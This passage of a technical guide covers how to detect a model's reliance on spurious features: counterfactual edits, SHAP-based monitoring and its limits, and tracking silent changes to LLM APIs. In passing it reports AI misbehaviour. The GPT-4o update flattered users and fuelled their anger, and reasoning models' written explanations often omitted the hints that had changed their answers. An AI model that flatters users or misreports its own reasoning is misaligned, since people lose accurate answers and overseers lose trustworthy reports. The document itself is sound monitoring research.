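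Suspicious features can also prove legitimate. Ravuru and Srivastava ran their search on two collections of film reviews and found words that raised the odds of a positive or negative label about fivefold. Reviewers use a word such as "dull" to criticize a film, which is what the task measures, so the word is a legitimate feature even though it looks like a shortcut from the statistics alone. The team could test 13 features across the two collections, and the model relied on none of them once the edits preserved the sentiment. That result partly follows from the design, because such an edit has to replace one negative word with another. Training the model to ignore the flagged words didn't help either, and accuracy on one collection went from 92.1% to 91.9%.

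For the triage model, the company can ask whether staff would change their own label if the feature changed. Nobody would call a message less urgent because it had lost its footer, so reliance on the footer is unintended. It is less clear whether the model should use the number of messages a customer has sent that day. Five messages may mean something has gone badly wrong, or the customer is impatient. The company has to decide whether persistent customers should get faster replies, since it can't find the answer by measuring the model.

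### The frozen-model argument

If a deployed model has not had any further training, an engineer may want to rule out reliance altogether. The argument runs as follows:

1. A frozen model's weights do not change.
2. Fixed weights compute a fixed function.
3. That function determines how much each feature influences the output.
4. So a frozen model cannot begin to attend to anything new.
5. So reliance on a feature cannot explain why a frozen model's errors have risen.

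A frozen model can't pick up a shortcut from the messages it processes, so the argument is right on that point. If the context and settings have also stayed the same, replaying an old message will give the old output, apart from noise. But reliance on a shortcut can still cause errors to rise in three ways, each of which invalidates a different step of the argument.

Premise 1 is false if someone has trained the model further without telling the people who run it. Reliance that appears through this training is called new reliance. Premise 2 is true only of the whole function $f(w, c, x^*, r)$. With $w$ fixed, a different prompt or memory $c$ can still change how the output depends on the message, which is called context-induced reliance. Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4, because reliance that stays constant can start to cause errors when the data change, which is called exposed reliance.

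The word "attend" in step 4 adds to the confusion. A frozen transformer LLM uses a fixed rule to calculate new attention weights for every input, so it can attend to a kind of footer it has never received before.

A measured rise in $R$ doesn't prove that the weights changed either. If a footer affects the model's output more in short messages than in long ones, $R$ will rise when short messages become more common. To compare reliance before and after a suspected change, the investigator should use the same messages both times.

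### New reliance

Further training can create reliance quickly. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained the open OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples, each linking a pair such as Paris and France. Each type of relation, such as place and country or film and director, had its own sentence pattern (a fixed sequence of parts of speech). All the patterns meant roughly "A is related to B", so the choice of pattern should not have mattered.

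The team then asked the models for the second half of each pair, using either the usual pattern or one from another type of relation. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, got 94% right with the usual pattern and 40% with the other. It still got 93% right when the team replaced key words in the usual pattern with their opposites. Recall of the pairs can't explain the drop to 40%, because the pairs were the same with both patterns. Earlier training probably doesn't explain it either, because the researchers had invented the link between pattern and relation.

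An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 appears to have made the model rely more on an unintended feature, the user's apparent wishes. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding such behaviour in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI began to restore the previous version three days after the release. It did not publish a measurement of how much the influence of users' apparent wishes had grown.

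Another case fits the definition less neatly, because the unintended feature was in the model's own answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this reward tended to score answers with those words above other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the personality's prompt as with it, so withdrawing the prompt alone would not have removed the habit. The audit also found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate references to the animal.

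### Exposed reliance

Suppose the triage model's training data came from a period when customers seldom wrote from their phones except in an emergency. The model learned to raise its score when a message had a phone footer. It now gets 13% of messages with a footer wrong and 3% of the rest. Then more customers start to write from their phones, and the share of messages with a footer rises from 10% to 40%.

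| | Footer on 10% of messages | Footer on 40% of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Text as sent | 0.1 × 13% + 0.9 × 3% = 4% | 0.4 × 13% + 0.6 × 3% = 7% |
| Footer deleted | 3% | 3% |

The weights are the same in every cell. Deleting the footer lowers the error rate on phone messages from 13% to 3%, so the footer must have changed the verdict on at least 10 of every 100.

The rise counts as drift, specifically covariate shift, because only the mix of inputs changed. The formula that separates mix from within-group changes attributes all three points to the mix, as it did when long messages became more common. The rise also counts as a fault in what the model learned, because the model's output depends on something that makes no difference to the correct answer. Both the shift and the fault were needed to produce the rise. With the old mix the error rate would have stayed at 4%, and without the reliance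 it would have been 3% at any mix. The fault was therefore already adding one point to the error rate under the old mix, when nobody was looking for it.

Choosing a repair depends on noticing both. Retraining on recent messages will weaken the model's reliance on footers only if footers no longer correlate with urgency in the new labels. Stripping footers from the text before it reaches the model would be simpler here.

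LLMs that give medical advice have a similar weakness. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine kinds of edit to patients' messages that left the medical facts unchanged, and gave both versions to four models, including GPT-4. Extra white space raised the rate of changed advice about managing at home by 6.4 percentage points, and dramatic or slangy language raised it by 12.9. Changes towards less care rose by 3.6 and 6.5 points respectively. The white-space result is easier to interpret because a simple text rule added the spaces without changing any words. Llama-3-8B, one of the four models tested, wrote the dramatic versions and may have altered more than the tone.

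*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that LLMs changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when a patient's gender or writing style changed and the clinical content did not. A hospital's model that performed well on tidy test cases could therefore make more errors after a new web form began to insert blank lines. If the form belonged to the hospital, the trigger would be a serving fault instead of drift, but the model would have relied on formatting from the start.

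The models in these medical studies are now old, but irrelevant details can still mislead newer reasoning models, at least in mathematics. *SWEET* (2026) measured how much accuracy five open-weight models lose to such details and substantially reduced the loss by editing the models' weights, without further training. The edits made performance worse on some combinations of model and test.

### Context-induced reliance

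If the company used an LLM for triage, someone might add a sentence to its prompt: "Customers who write from their phones are often travelling and need a quick answer." The footer could then start to affect the verdict even though the weights and the messages had not changed. The weights already gave the model the ability to follow such a hint, but its reliance on the footer would result from the added sentence and should end when someone deletes it.

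A prompt usually changes on a known date, but stored memory grows with use, so a model's behaviour towards one customer can shift over several weeks without any release. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) explains that memory systems extract short snippets from a user's past conversations, retrieve those that seem relevant to the new request and insert them into the context. It reports that the three popular systems it tested may increase sycophancy.

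*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real interactions from 38 users. Models tended to agree with users more when they had this context, and the largest increases occurred with user summaries stored in memory. The models also reflected users' viewpoints more, but only when they could infer those viewpoints accurately from the context. The size of the effect varied with the model and the kind of context, and 38 people are a small sample. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote more cautiously that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase.

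The effect depends on what a particular user's memory contains, so a test in a fresh session can miss it. An investigator needs to send the same request to the same version of the model several times with the stored memory and several times without it. If the effect appears only with the memory, going back to older weights may not help, since the older model could respond to the memory in the same way.

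## Tests that show which features a model uses

The best evidence that a model relies on a feature comes from an experiment in which an engineer adds or removes only that feature and compares the results. For example, an engineer can compare an LLM's runs on the same request with and without its stored memory. Comparing error rates between groups of inputs gives weaker evidence. Feature attribution, which assigns each feature a share of a prediction, gives even weaker evidence, but it is popular because software can compute it for every prediction without labels.

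### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit is a copy of an input with one feature changed. To test whether the model uses the phone footer, the triage company's engineers would take a few hundred recent messages that have one, delete it from a copy of each, and run both versions with the same weights and settings. They should also add footers to messages without one, since the effect may differ between short notes typed on a phone and long messages written at a desk. The engineers need no labels for this test because they count changed verdicts, not errors.

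Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured reliance in image classifiers by adding a signal, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. If $s$ is the signal and $j$ is the class that went with it in training, their score is

$$P\big(f(x+s) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

The score for a signal is the share of inputs that switch to class $j$ when the signal is added, among inputs that lacked the signal and that the model had assigned to another class. A model counted as relying on a signal if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.10 for every signal tested.

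The number of pairs needed depends on how often the edit changes the classifier's verdict. If the classifier has no randomness and the edit changes its verdict on a share $q$ of messages, $n$ pairs will include at least one change with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. In the earlier example, the footer changed the verdict on at least 10% of phone messages, so 29 pairs would give at least a 95% chance of seeing a change. For the same chance of seeing an effect on 1% of messages, the company would need about 300 pairs.

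An LLM's verdict can change between runs without any edit, so a few changes prove nothing. But noise should push verdicts in both directions about equally. If $b$ messages go from routine to urgent when engineers add a footer, and $c$ go the other way, the usual test for paired data is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

With 200 pairs, 24 changes to urgent and 6 to routine give a $z$ of 3.3, which noise would rarely produce.

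For a feature that varies continuously, the engineers also have to choose which values to try. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give a guarantee for this case. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the feature, and the engineers want to know whether it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ anywhere within a range $\delta$. Trying $n$ random values will detect such a change with probability

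$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five values give a 92% chance. For ten features that can vary together, the paper estimates that a 90% chance requires roughly 20,000 evaluations. Testing one suspected feature therefore takes few evaluations, but searching blindly through combinations soon becomes impractical.

Edits mislead if they change more than the engineer intended. Deleting a footer may leave a blank line, and Gourabathina and colleagues found that extra white space alone altered LLMs' medical advice. An edit can also produce an input unlike anything in the training data. If an engineer sets a customer's message count to zero but the text still includes "this is my fifth message today", the verdict may change because of the contradiction. As a control, the engineers can delete another line of similar length from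 the same messages and check that fewer verdicts change, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches of their X-rays. Taking replacement values from real messages that are similar in other respects also helps.

### Error rates with and without the feature

In the earlier footer example, a sample of 1,000 messages from the week when the error rate was 7% would contain 52 errors among 400 phone messages (13%) and 18 among the other 600 (3%). The difference between these rates gives a $z$ of about 6, so it is not luck, but it doesn't show that the footer causes the errors. People may write more hastily on their phones, and a model that ignored footers could have the same two error rates.

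Comparing only messages of similar length would remove one such difference between the groups, but not the differences that nobody recorded. Deleting the footer removes all these differences, because the customer's own words stay the same.

The direction of the errors can help show whether the model uses the footer. A model that raises its urgency score for footers should mostly make false alarms on phone messages. If 46 of the 52 errors are routine messages marked urgent, this fits that explanation, whereas a majority of missed emergencies would count against it. Group error rates also measure harm directly. Editing footers in unlabeled messages can show that a footer changes verdicts, but not whether the changes are mistakes.

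### How attribution monitoring works

SHAP, the best-known attribution method, uses the Shapley value, which Zhang and colleagues used to divide a fall in performance among several shifts. SHAP divides a single prediction among the input's features. For feature $j$ out of $p$, the share is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(T\cup\{j\}) - v(T)\big]$$

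where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(T)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $T$ are known. The shares add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average output. If the model simply adds up independent features, each multiplied by a coefficient $a_j$, the formula reduces to $a_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, where $\mu_j$ is the feature's average.

Monitoring takes three steps:

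1. Compute SHAP values for a reference sample, usually training data, and average their absolute size for each feature.
2. Do the same for a sample of live data.
3. Compare the two rankings and raise an alarm if they differ too much.

Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe an early commercial version. It compares rankings with a score called NDCG, for normalized discounted cumulative gain. If $a(f)$ is a feature's average attribution in the reference data, $f_i$ is the feature ranked $i$th there and $f'_i$ the one ranked $i$th in live data, then

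$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

The score is 1 if the order is unchanged, and the service raised an alert below 0.9.

Suppose the triage model adds 0.2 to its urgency score for a footer, and footers appear on 10% of the reference messages. A message with a footer gets an attribution of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and a message without one gets −0.02. The average absolute attribution is 0.036. If 40% of incoming messages later have footers, the average rises to 0.084 against the same reference messages. The model has not changed, and deleting a footer still lowers the score by 0.2. The average absolute attribution has more than doubled only because footers have become more common.

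If words about deadlines have an average attribution of 0.120 and message length has one of 0.080, the footer has risen from third place to second. NDCG is 0.97, so the monitor raises no alert. NDCG would fall to about 0.8 only if the footer reached first place. The monitor therefore misses a large change in the inputs, and even if it raised an alert, the engineers would not know whether the model's reliance on the footer had changed.

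In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) use a more sensitive comparison. They compute SHAP values for held-out reference data and for new data, then train a classifier to tell the two sets of values apart. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish them. If it can, its coefficients show which features' attributions have changed.

One test used a model that had learned to multiply two features. In the new data, each feature had the same distribution as before, but the correlation between them had risen from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 samples, KS tests on the separate features detected no shift ($p$ = 0.33 and 0.60), while the same tests on the SHAP values gave $p$-values below $10^{-147}$. Mougan and colleagues also shifted a feature that had no bearing on the correct answer, and the attributions did not change. The method responds little to drift in features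 that the model doesn't use.

But the weights stayed the same in both tests. Mougan and colleagues describe a shift in attributions as a change in the model's behaviour, which is true only in the sense that the model is processing different inputs. Their method, like others that use no labels, can't detect concept drift. To distinguish a change in how the model uses features from a change in its inputs, the company would have to compute attributions for the old and new models on the same messages.

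### Attribution tests from 2026

In *FMMO*, published in September 2026, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan tested the opposite failure, in which attributions stay the same while performance falls. They trained random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which both combine many decision trees, on five datasets. They added random noise to the test data and scored the models on it without retraining.

With noise in synthetic data, the random forest's AUC fell from 94.7 to 84.6, but the five features with the largest average SHAP values kept the same order. With a different kind of noise in data on crime in American communities, the AUC fell from 90.2 to 81.1, and only one of the top three features stayed in the top three. With noise in consumer spending data, the AUC stayed at 87.0 and the top five features did not change.

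Rankings can stay stable in this way because average absolute values don't show whether a feature raised or lowered each score. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to the score of messages that mention a deadline and subtracts 0.3 from the rest. If a fault shuffles this feature's values among the messages, its average absolute attribution is still 0.3, although it now moves many of the scores in the wrong direction.

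Zafar and colleagues also added drift to age and race in COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants used to predict reoffending. They measured the false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders whom the model flagged.

| False positive rate | Original data | Low drift | High drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 37.8% | 44.5% | 70.4% |
| Privileged group | 10.2% | 13.2% | 36.2% |

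Under high drift, accuracy fell by only about four points in each group even though the model wrongly flagged many more people, so it must have missed fewer reoffenders. Age was not among the top five SHAP features before or after the drift. An auditor who looked only at the ranking would have found nothing wrong, but one who checked group error rates would have seen the harm as soon as labels arrived.

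The models were frozen, so a test of which features they rely on should have found no change. The paper presents the stable attributions as a blind spot, which is fair if the aim is to detect a loss of performance. It proposes combining SHAP with a drift detector, an estimate of performance based on the model's confidence, and a simple decision tree fitted to imitate the model. The combined method flags the model for an audit if any of these changes enough. It flagged an audit in all 22 comparisons in the main results, including those with almost no loss of AUC. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on catching real problems and that false alarms need more testing.

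*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (October 2026) examines a frozen model separately from retrained ones. It uses the card-fraud records in which it had found covariate shift but no sign of concept drift. The study trained an Isolation Forest, which flags transactions that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest, on the earliest 60% of the records. It used four later windows of 59,054 transactions each for testing and for training newer models.

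To check the attributions, the study set the five features with the highest attributions to their median values in the training data and measured how much the fraud score changed. For the frozen model, the average relative change fell from 0.0349 in the first window to 0.0317 in the last, a drop of 9.1%. The paper treats this as a loss of fidelity, meaning that the attributions described the model less accurately. But later transactions may have had values closer to the training medians, in which case replacing them would change the score less even if the attributions were just as accurate.

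When the study edited a retrained model's inputs, changing the frozen model's top five features moved the score 72% to 77% as much as changing the retrained model's own top five. Changing random features had far less effect. Retraining had therefore partly changed which features mattered most, and the gap between the two sets' effects did not grow from one window to the next. The result covers one dataset, one type of detector and one attribution method. Still, a company that explains its decisions to customers should compute new attributions after each update.

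Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, argue that attribution monitoring doesn't explain why performance fell, because a model may cope well with a shift in an important feature. Their method uses optimal transport to pair each new input with its most likely earlier version. It then restores some features to their earlier values and divides the estimated change in performance among the features. This is close to automated counterfactual editing, but it depends on the pairing, and optimal transport gave poor estimates in tests by Leest and colleagues when the customers themselves had changed.

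### Do attributions describe the model at all?

An attribution method can produce a convincing map that has little to do with what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, proposed replacing the model's trained weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and checking whether the map changes. A map that stays the same can't be evidence of what the trained weights contain. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods tested fully passed both this check and a second one, which used models trained on random labels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of guided backpropagation, whose maps looked much the same even after every layer had random weights.

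*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the test depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that outline it. The paper therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained model and gave a visibly different map for the random one. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful, but passing either version shows only that the map depends somewhat on the weights.

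Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues then tested whether explanations help people find a shortcut they don't know about. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, adding a tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the images in one class. When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images containing it, attribution maps highlighted it. But the maps also highlighted the tag for normal models that didn't use it. The blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

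They also showed explanations to 200 people, who rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model. Half of these people had not been told about possible shortcuts. This half gave a model with a shortcut a median rating of 3 with each type of explanation and 4 without any, so the explanations made them more doubtful, but they did not clearly reject the model. Among the people who knew what to look for, only those who received TCAV explanations rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV is the method that misjudged the role of colour in Goyal and colleagues' experiment.

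Heatmaps may contain information about a model's shortcuts even if people can't find it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained 100 models with a shortcut and 100 without for each of three artificial signals in pictures of simple shapes. A classifier trained on the heatmaps of 70 models of each kind sorted the remaining 60 models' heatmaps correctly 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the signal. This is a good reply to the claim that heatmaps contain nothing useful, but the triage company couldn't easily copy the method, because it would need many models known to have the shortcut, and someone would already have to suspect that shortcut.

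Bilodeau and colleagues raise a more basic objection to SHAP and to Integrated Gradients, another widely used method. Both methods are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline such as the average output. They are also linear, which here means that if a model adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect.

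A model with one feature shows the problem, because completeness forces the attribution to equal $f(x)$ minus the average output. If three such models each give a score of 0.5 to a customer who has sent three messages, each attribution is 0.5 minus that model's average output.

| Near three messages, the score | Average output | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Does not change | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Does not change | 0.5 | 0 |
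| Rises steeply | 0.5 | 0 |

An attribution of zero therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature, and a positive one doesn't mean that a small change would alter the score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general result. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has near an input. Let sensitivity and specificity be the guaranteed chances of recognizing each behaviour, whichever model is in use. Then

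$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

Random guessing does equally well. The proof assumes that the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood. Both conditions normally hold for neural networks.

The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked the attributions by changing features directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as the gradient (the slope of the output at the input), sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

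These tests concerned small changes in features with many possible values. The proof does not directly cover a feature with only two values, such as a footer that is either present or absent. In the additive triage model above, an engineer could recover the footer's effect of 0.2 exactly from its SHAP values. If the footer's effect depends on other features, the average becomes harder to interpret. Deleting the footer is a more direct test in either case.

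Correlated features also make attributions unreliable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated, and recommends attributing to groups instead. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that with correlated features, no ranking that includes every feature can be both faithful to each model and stable under retraining. In a credit model, for example, income and the ratio of debt to income contain much of the same information, so training with one random seed may produce a model that relies on income, and another seed may produce one that relies on the ratio. Where two such features are interchangeable, their order can flip in up to half of retrainings. Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets.

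One recommendation is to average SHAP values over at least 25 models trained with different seeds, which brings the flip rate below 1% and reports interchangeable features as tied. The average describes what the training procedure typically produces. A company investigating one faulty model needs to know what that model does, so it should keep that model's own attributions, even though another seed might have changed them. If a new top feature appears after retraining, the model's reliance on its features may really have changed, but only because of the seed.

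### Finding a suspect

All of these methods work best when someone already has a feature in mind. An engineer has to think of footers before testing what happens when one is deleted, and has to know how to divide the messages before comparing two groups. SHAP ranks every column of a table, but it can't rank a feature that nobody has defined as a column. In text, it may assign small shares of a prediction to "Sent", "from", "my" and "phone", but a person still has to recognize that these words form a footer. Highlighting regions of an image has a similar limit, because a background's blur has no location separate from the background itself.

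Engineers can cluster the errors to find features that might be causing them. They convert each misclassified message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar messages have similar numbers. An algorithm groups the nearby ones, and a person reads some messages from each group to find out what they share. In the week at 7%, 52 of the 70 misclassified messages (74%) have a phone footer, compared with 348 of the 930 correctly classified ones (37%). A person reading the misclassified messages would probably notice the footer after a dozen of them.

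The engineers need to compare the errors with correct verdicts, because a trait may be common among errors only because it is common everywhere. If they examine enough traits, one will also stand out by luck, so they should look for suspicious traits in one half of the data and check them in the other, as SHIFT does. The choice of embedding also matters, because one designed to capture meaning may almost ignore a standard footer and scatter the errors across clusters about deliveries and refunds.

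Clustering also can't find a shortcut that hasn't yet caused many errors. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network did well on new images from the hospitals it had trained on, so its errors there would have been little evidence that it recognized the hospital. It can help to search the training data for features that occur unusually often with one label, as Ravuru and Srivastava did, or to compare the internals of two versions of a model. Each method produces candidate features, and counterfactual edits then show which ones the model relies on.

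### Asking a language model for its reasons

If the triage model is an LLM, an engineer can also ask it why it marked a message as urgent, but the reply may not describe how the model reached its verdict. People often cite deadlines and missing parcels when they explain why a message is urgent, so a model trained on human writing will tend to give the same reasons, whether or not its verdict depended on a phone footer.

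In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions the features that change their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. In cases where adding the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers knew that the hint mattered only because they had run this counterfactual edit. Those models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the test shows that an explanation that leaves out a feature is poor evidence that the model ignored it.

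Further training can make a model's statements about itself even less reliable. Graham and colleagues' insecure-code model gave incompatible answers about who it was, so an investigator who asked only once might have believed whichever answer came up.

Self-explanations are still a quick way to find features to test. If the LLM mentions the footer in several replies, the engineers should test the footer next. They can also measure how well the LLM predicts its own behaviour by asking it in a fresh session whether its verdict would change without the footer, then deleting the footer to check. If deleting the footer changes 20 verdicts in 200, an LLM that always predicts "no change" will be right 90% of the time. Its predictions are therefore useful only if they also identify many of the 20 verdicts that change.

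## Finding out whether, how and why the model itself changed

A counterfactual edit shows what one version of a model relies on, but not whether last month's version relied on the same thing. Further training creates new reliance by changing the model's weights, so an investigator has to compare two versions to find it. With a rented LLM, the investigator may first have to find out whether the provider has changed the model.

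### The dispute over GPT-4

By the summer of 2023, many users of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, were convinced that it had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, seemed to confirm this. They compared the March and June versions, which OpenAI offered side by side, on several tasks, including deciding whether a number such as 17,077 is prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version correctly classified 97.6% of 500 numbers and the June version only 2.4%.

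Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that can't tell primes from composites would score 100% on such a test if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "composite". When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that the default answer had changed and that both versions were equally bad at the task.

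Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to a revised version of their paper that October. Its breakdown of right and wrong answers gives these figures:

| Share of correct answers | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The June version answered "composite" for 98.7% of the numbers (the paper misprints the sum as 99.7%), so its answer hardly depended on the number.

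The March version did better than Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict suggests, though perhaps not by much. About 67% of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. A model that looked only at the last digit, and called everything else prime, would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, or 84% overall, which matches the March version's score. The match may be partly luck, but Chen and colleagues report that the March version recognized numbers divisible by 2 or 5, and that it once wrongly wrote that 4,323 is not divisible by 3. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30 to prevent this kind of shortcut, which would explain why the March version failed on their numbers.

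Most of the fall seems to come from the June version no longer reasoning step by step when the prompt asked it to. Its answers averaged 4 characters, compared with 638 for the March version. When Chen and colleagues dropped the request for steps, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so the gap shrank from 33 points to 9. A second task was to count "happy" numbers, which eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of the squares of their digits. There the score fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the request for steps, but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% without it.

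Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour in response to a particular prompt. Providers regularly fine-tune their models (train them further on a smaller set of examples), which can change behaviour a lot while leaving capability mostly intact. In slides from October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) add that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the capability. They also accept that a user whose prompt has stopped working may not care about the distinction.

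The coding results show how much a measured change can depend on the scoring. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10% on 50 problems, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that the testing website could not run. With the extra text removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%. Whether a company recorded better or worse results would therefore have depended on whether its software stripped the marks.

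Noise can't explain differences this large. Chen and colleagues measured it on one task, answering opinion-survey questions. GPT-3.5, an older model, changed its answer to 27% of the questions between March and June. Two runs of the March version disagreed on only 2.8% of questions, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%.

The triage company could make the prime-number mistake if it built its test set from old complaints, since all of those messages would be urgent. If a new version marked fewer messages as urgent, whether or not they were, its score on that set would drop, and the test wouldn't show that it also raised fewer false alarms.

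### Detecting a change from a single token

Chen and colleagues knew they were comparing two versions, but customers of an LLM provider often don't know whether the model has changed, because the provider can change what it serves under the same name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to check, using the log probabilities that some providers return. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its top few candidates for the next token, and they contain more information than the chosen token alone.

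The test compares two periods:

1. In each period, send the same prompt $N$ times and ask for one token of output. The prompt can be the single letter "x".
2. If a token is missing from one reply's list of candidates, give it the lowest log probability on that list, because its real value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all $m$ tokens.

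The result is the test statistic:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose three tokens averaged −0.10, −2.50 and −4.00 in the first period and −0.12, −2.20 and −4.40 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.30 and 0.40, so $S$ is 0.24.

Whether 0.24 is large depends on how much the values fluctuate anyway, since log probabilities vary between identical requests with the other requests in the batch. A permutation test measures this. If nothing changed, it makes no difference which replies came from which period. So the investigator pools all $2N$ replies, splits them at random into two groups of $N$, and recalculates $S$. After $B$ such splits, the $p$-value is the share of them that gave a value at least as large as the real one:

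$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\{S^{(b)} \geq S\}$$

If 3 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.24, $\hat{p}$ is 0.003, and the two periods probably differ.

The log probabilities a model gives in response to the letter "x" can reveal a change in how it handles medical questions, because fine-tuning usually changes nearly all the weights a little and so affects unrelated prompts too. Chauvin and colleagues tested this method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They had fine-tuned some on as little as one example, and in others removed weights or added random noise to them. The method's AUC for telling altered versions from originals was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions. The error bars overlap, so the difference in accuracy may not be real, but log probabilities are much cheaper to use. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year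 would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

Changes made with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, were hard to detect with any of the methods. After one step, LoRA had changed one model's weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning had. The test could therefore miss a small LoRA update by a provider.

The team then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. Testing at the usual 5% level would have produced about 230 false alarms a day, so they instead compared each day's replies with the next day's and raised an alarm only if $S$ was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

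Even with this strict rule, the team found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven of the ten providers, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of them affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are public. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

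So the changes are still only suspected, and their causes are unknown. The statistic rises if a provider fine-tunes the model, stores its weights with fewer digits to save money, edits a hidden standing instruction or moves to different hardware. In the triage model's terms, it detects a change in $w$ or $c$ but doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't measure harm. At one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider's software converts tokens to text.

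### A version that needs only the output

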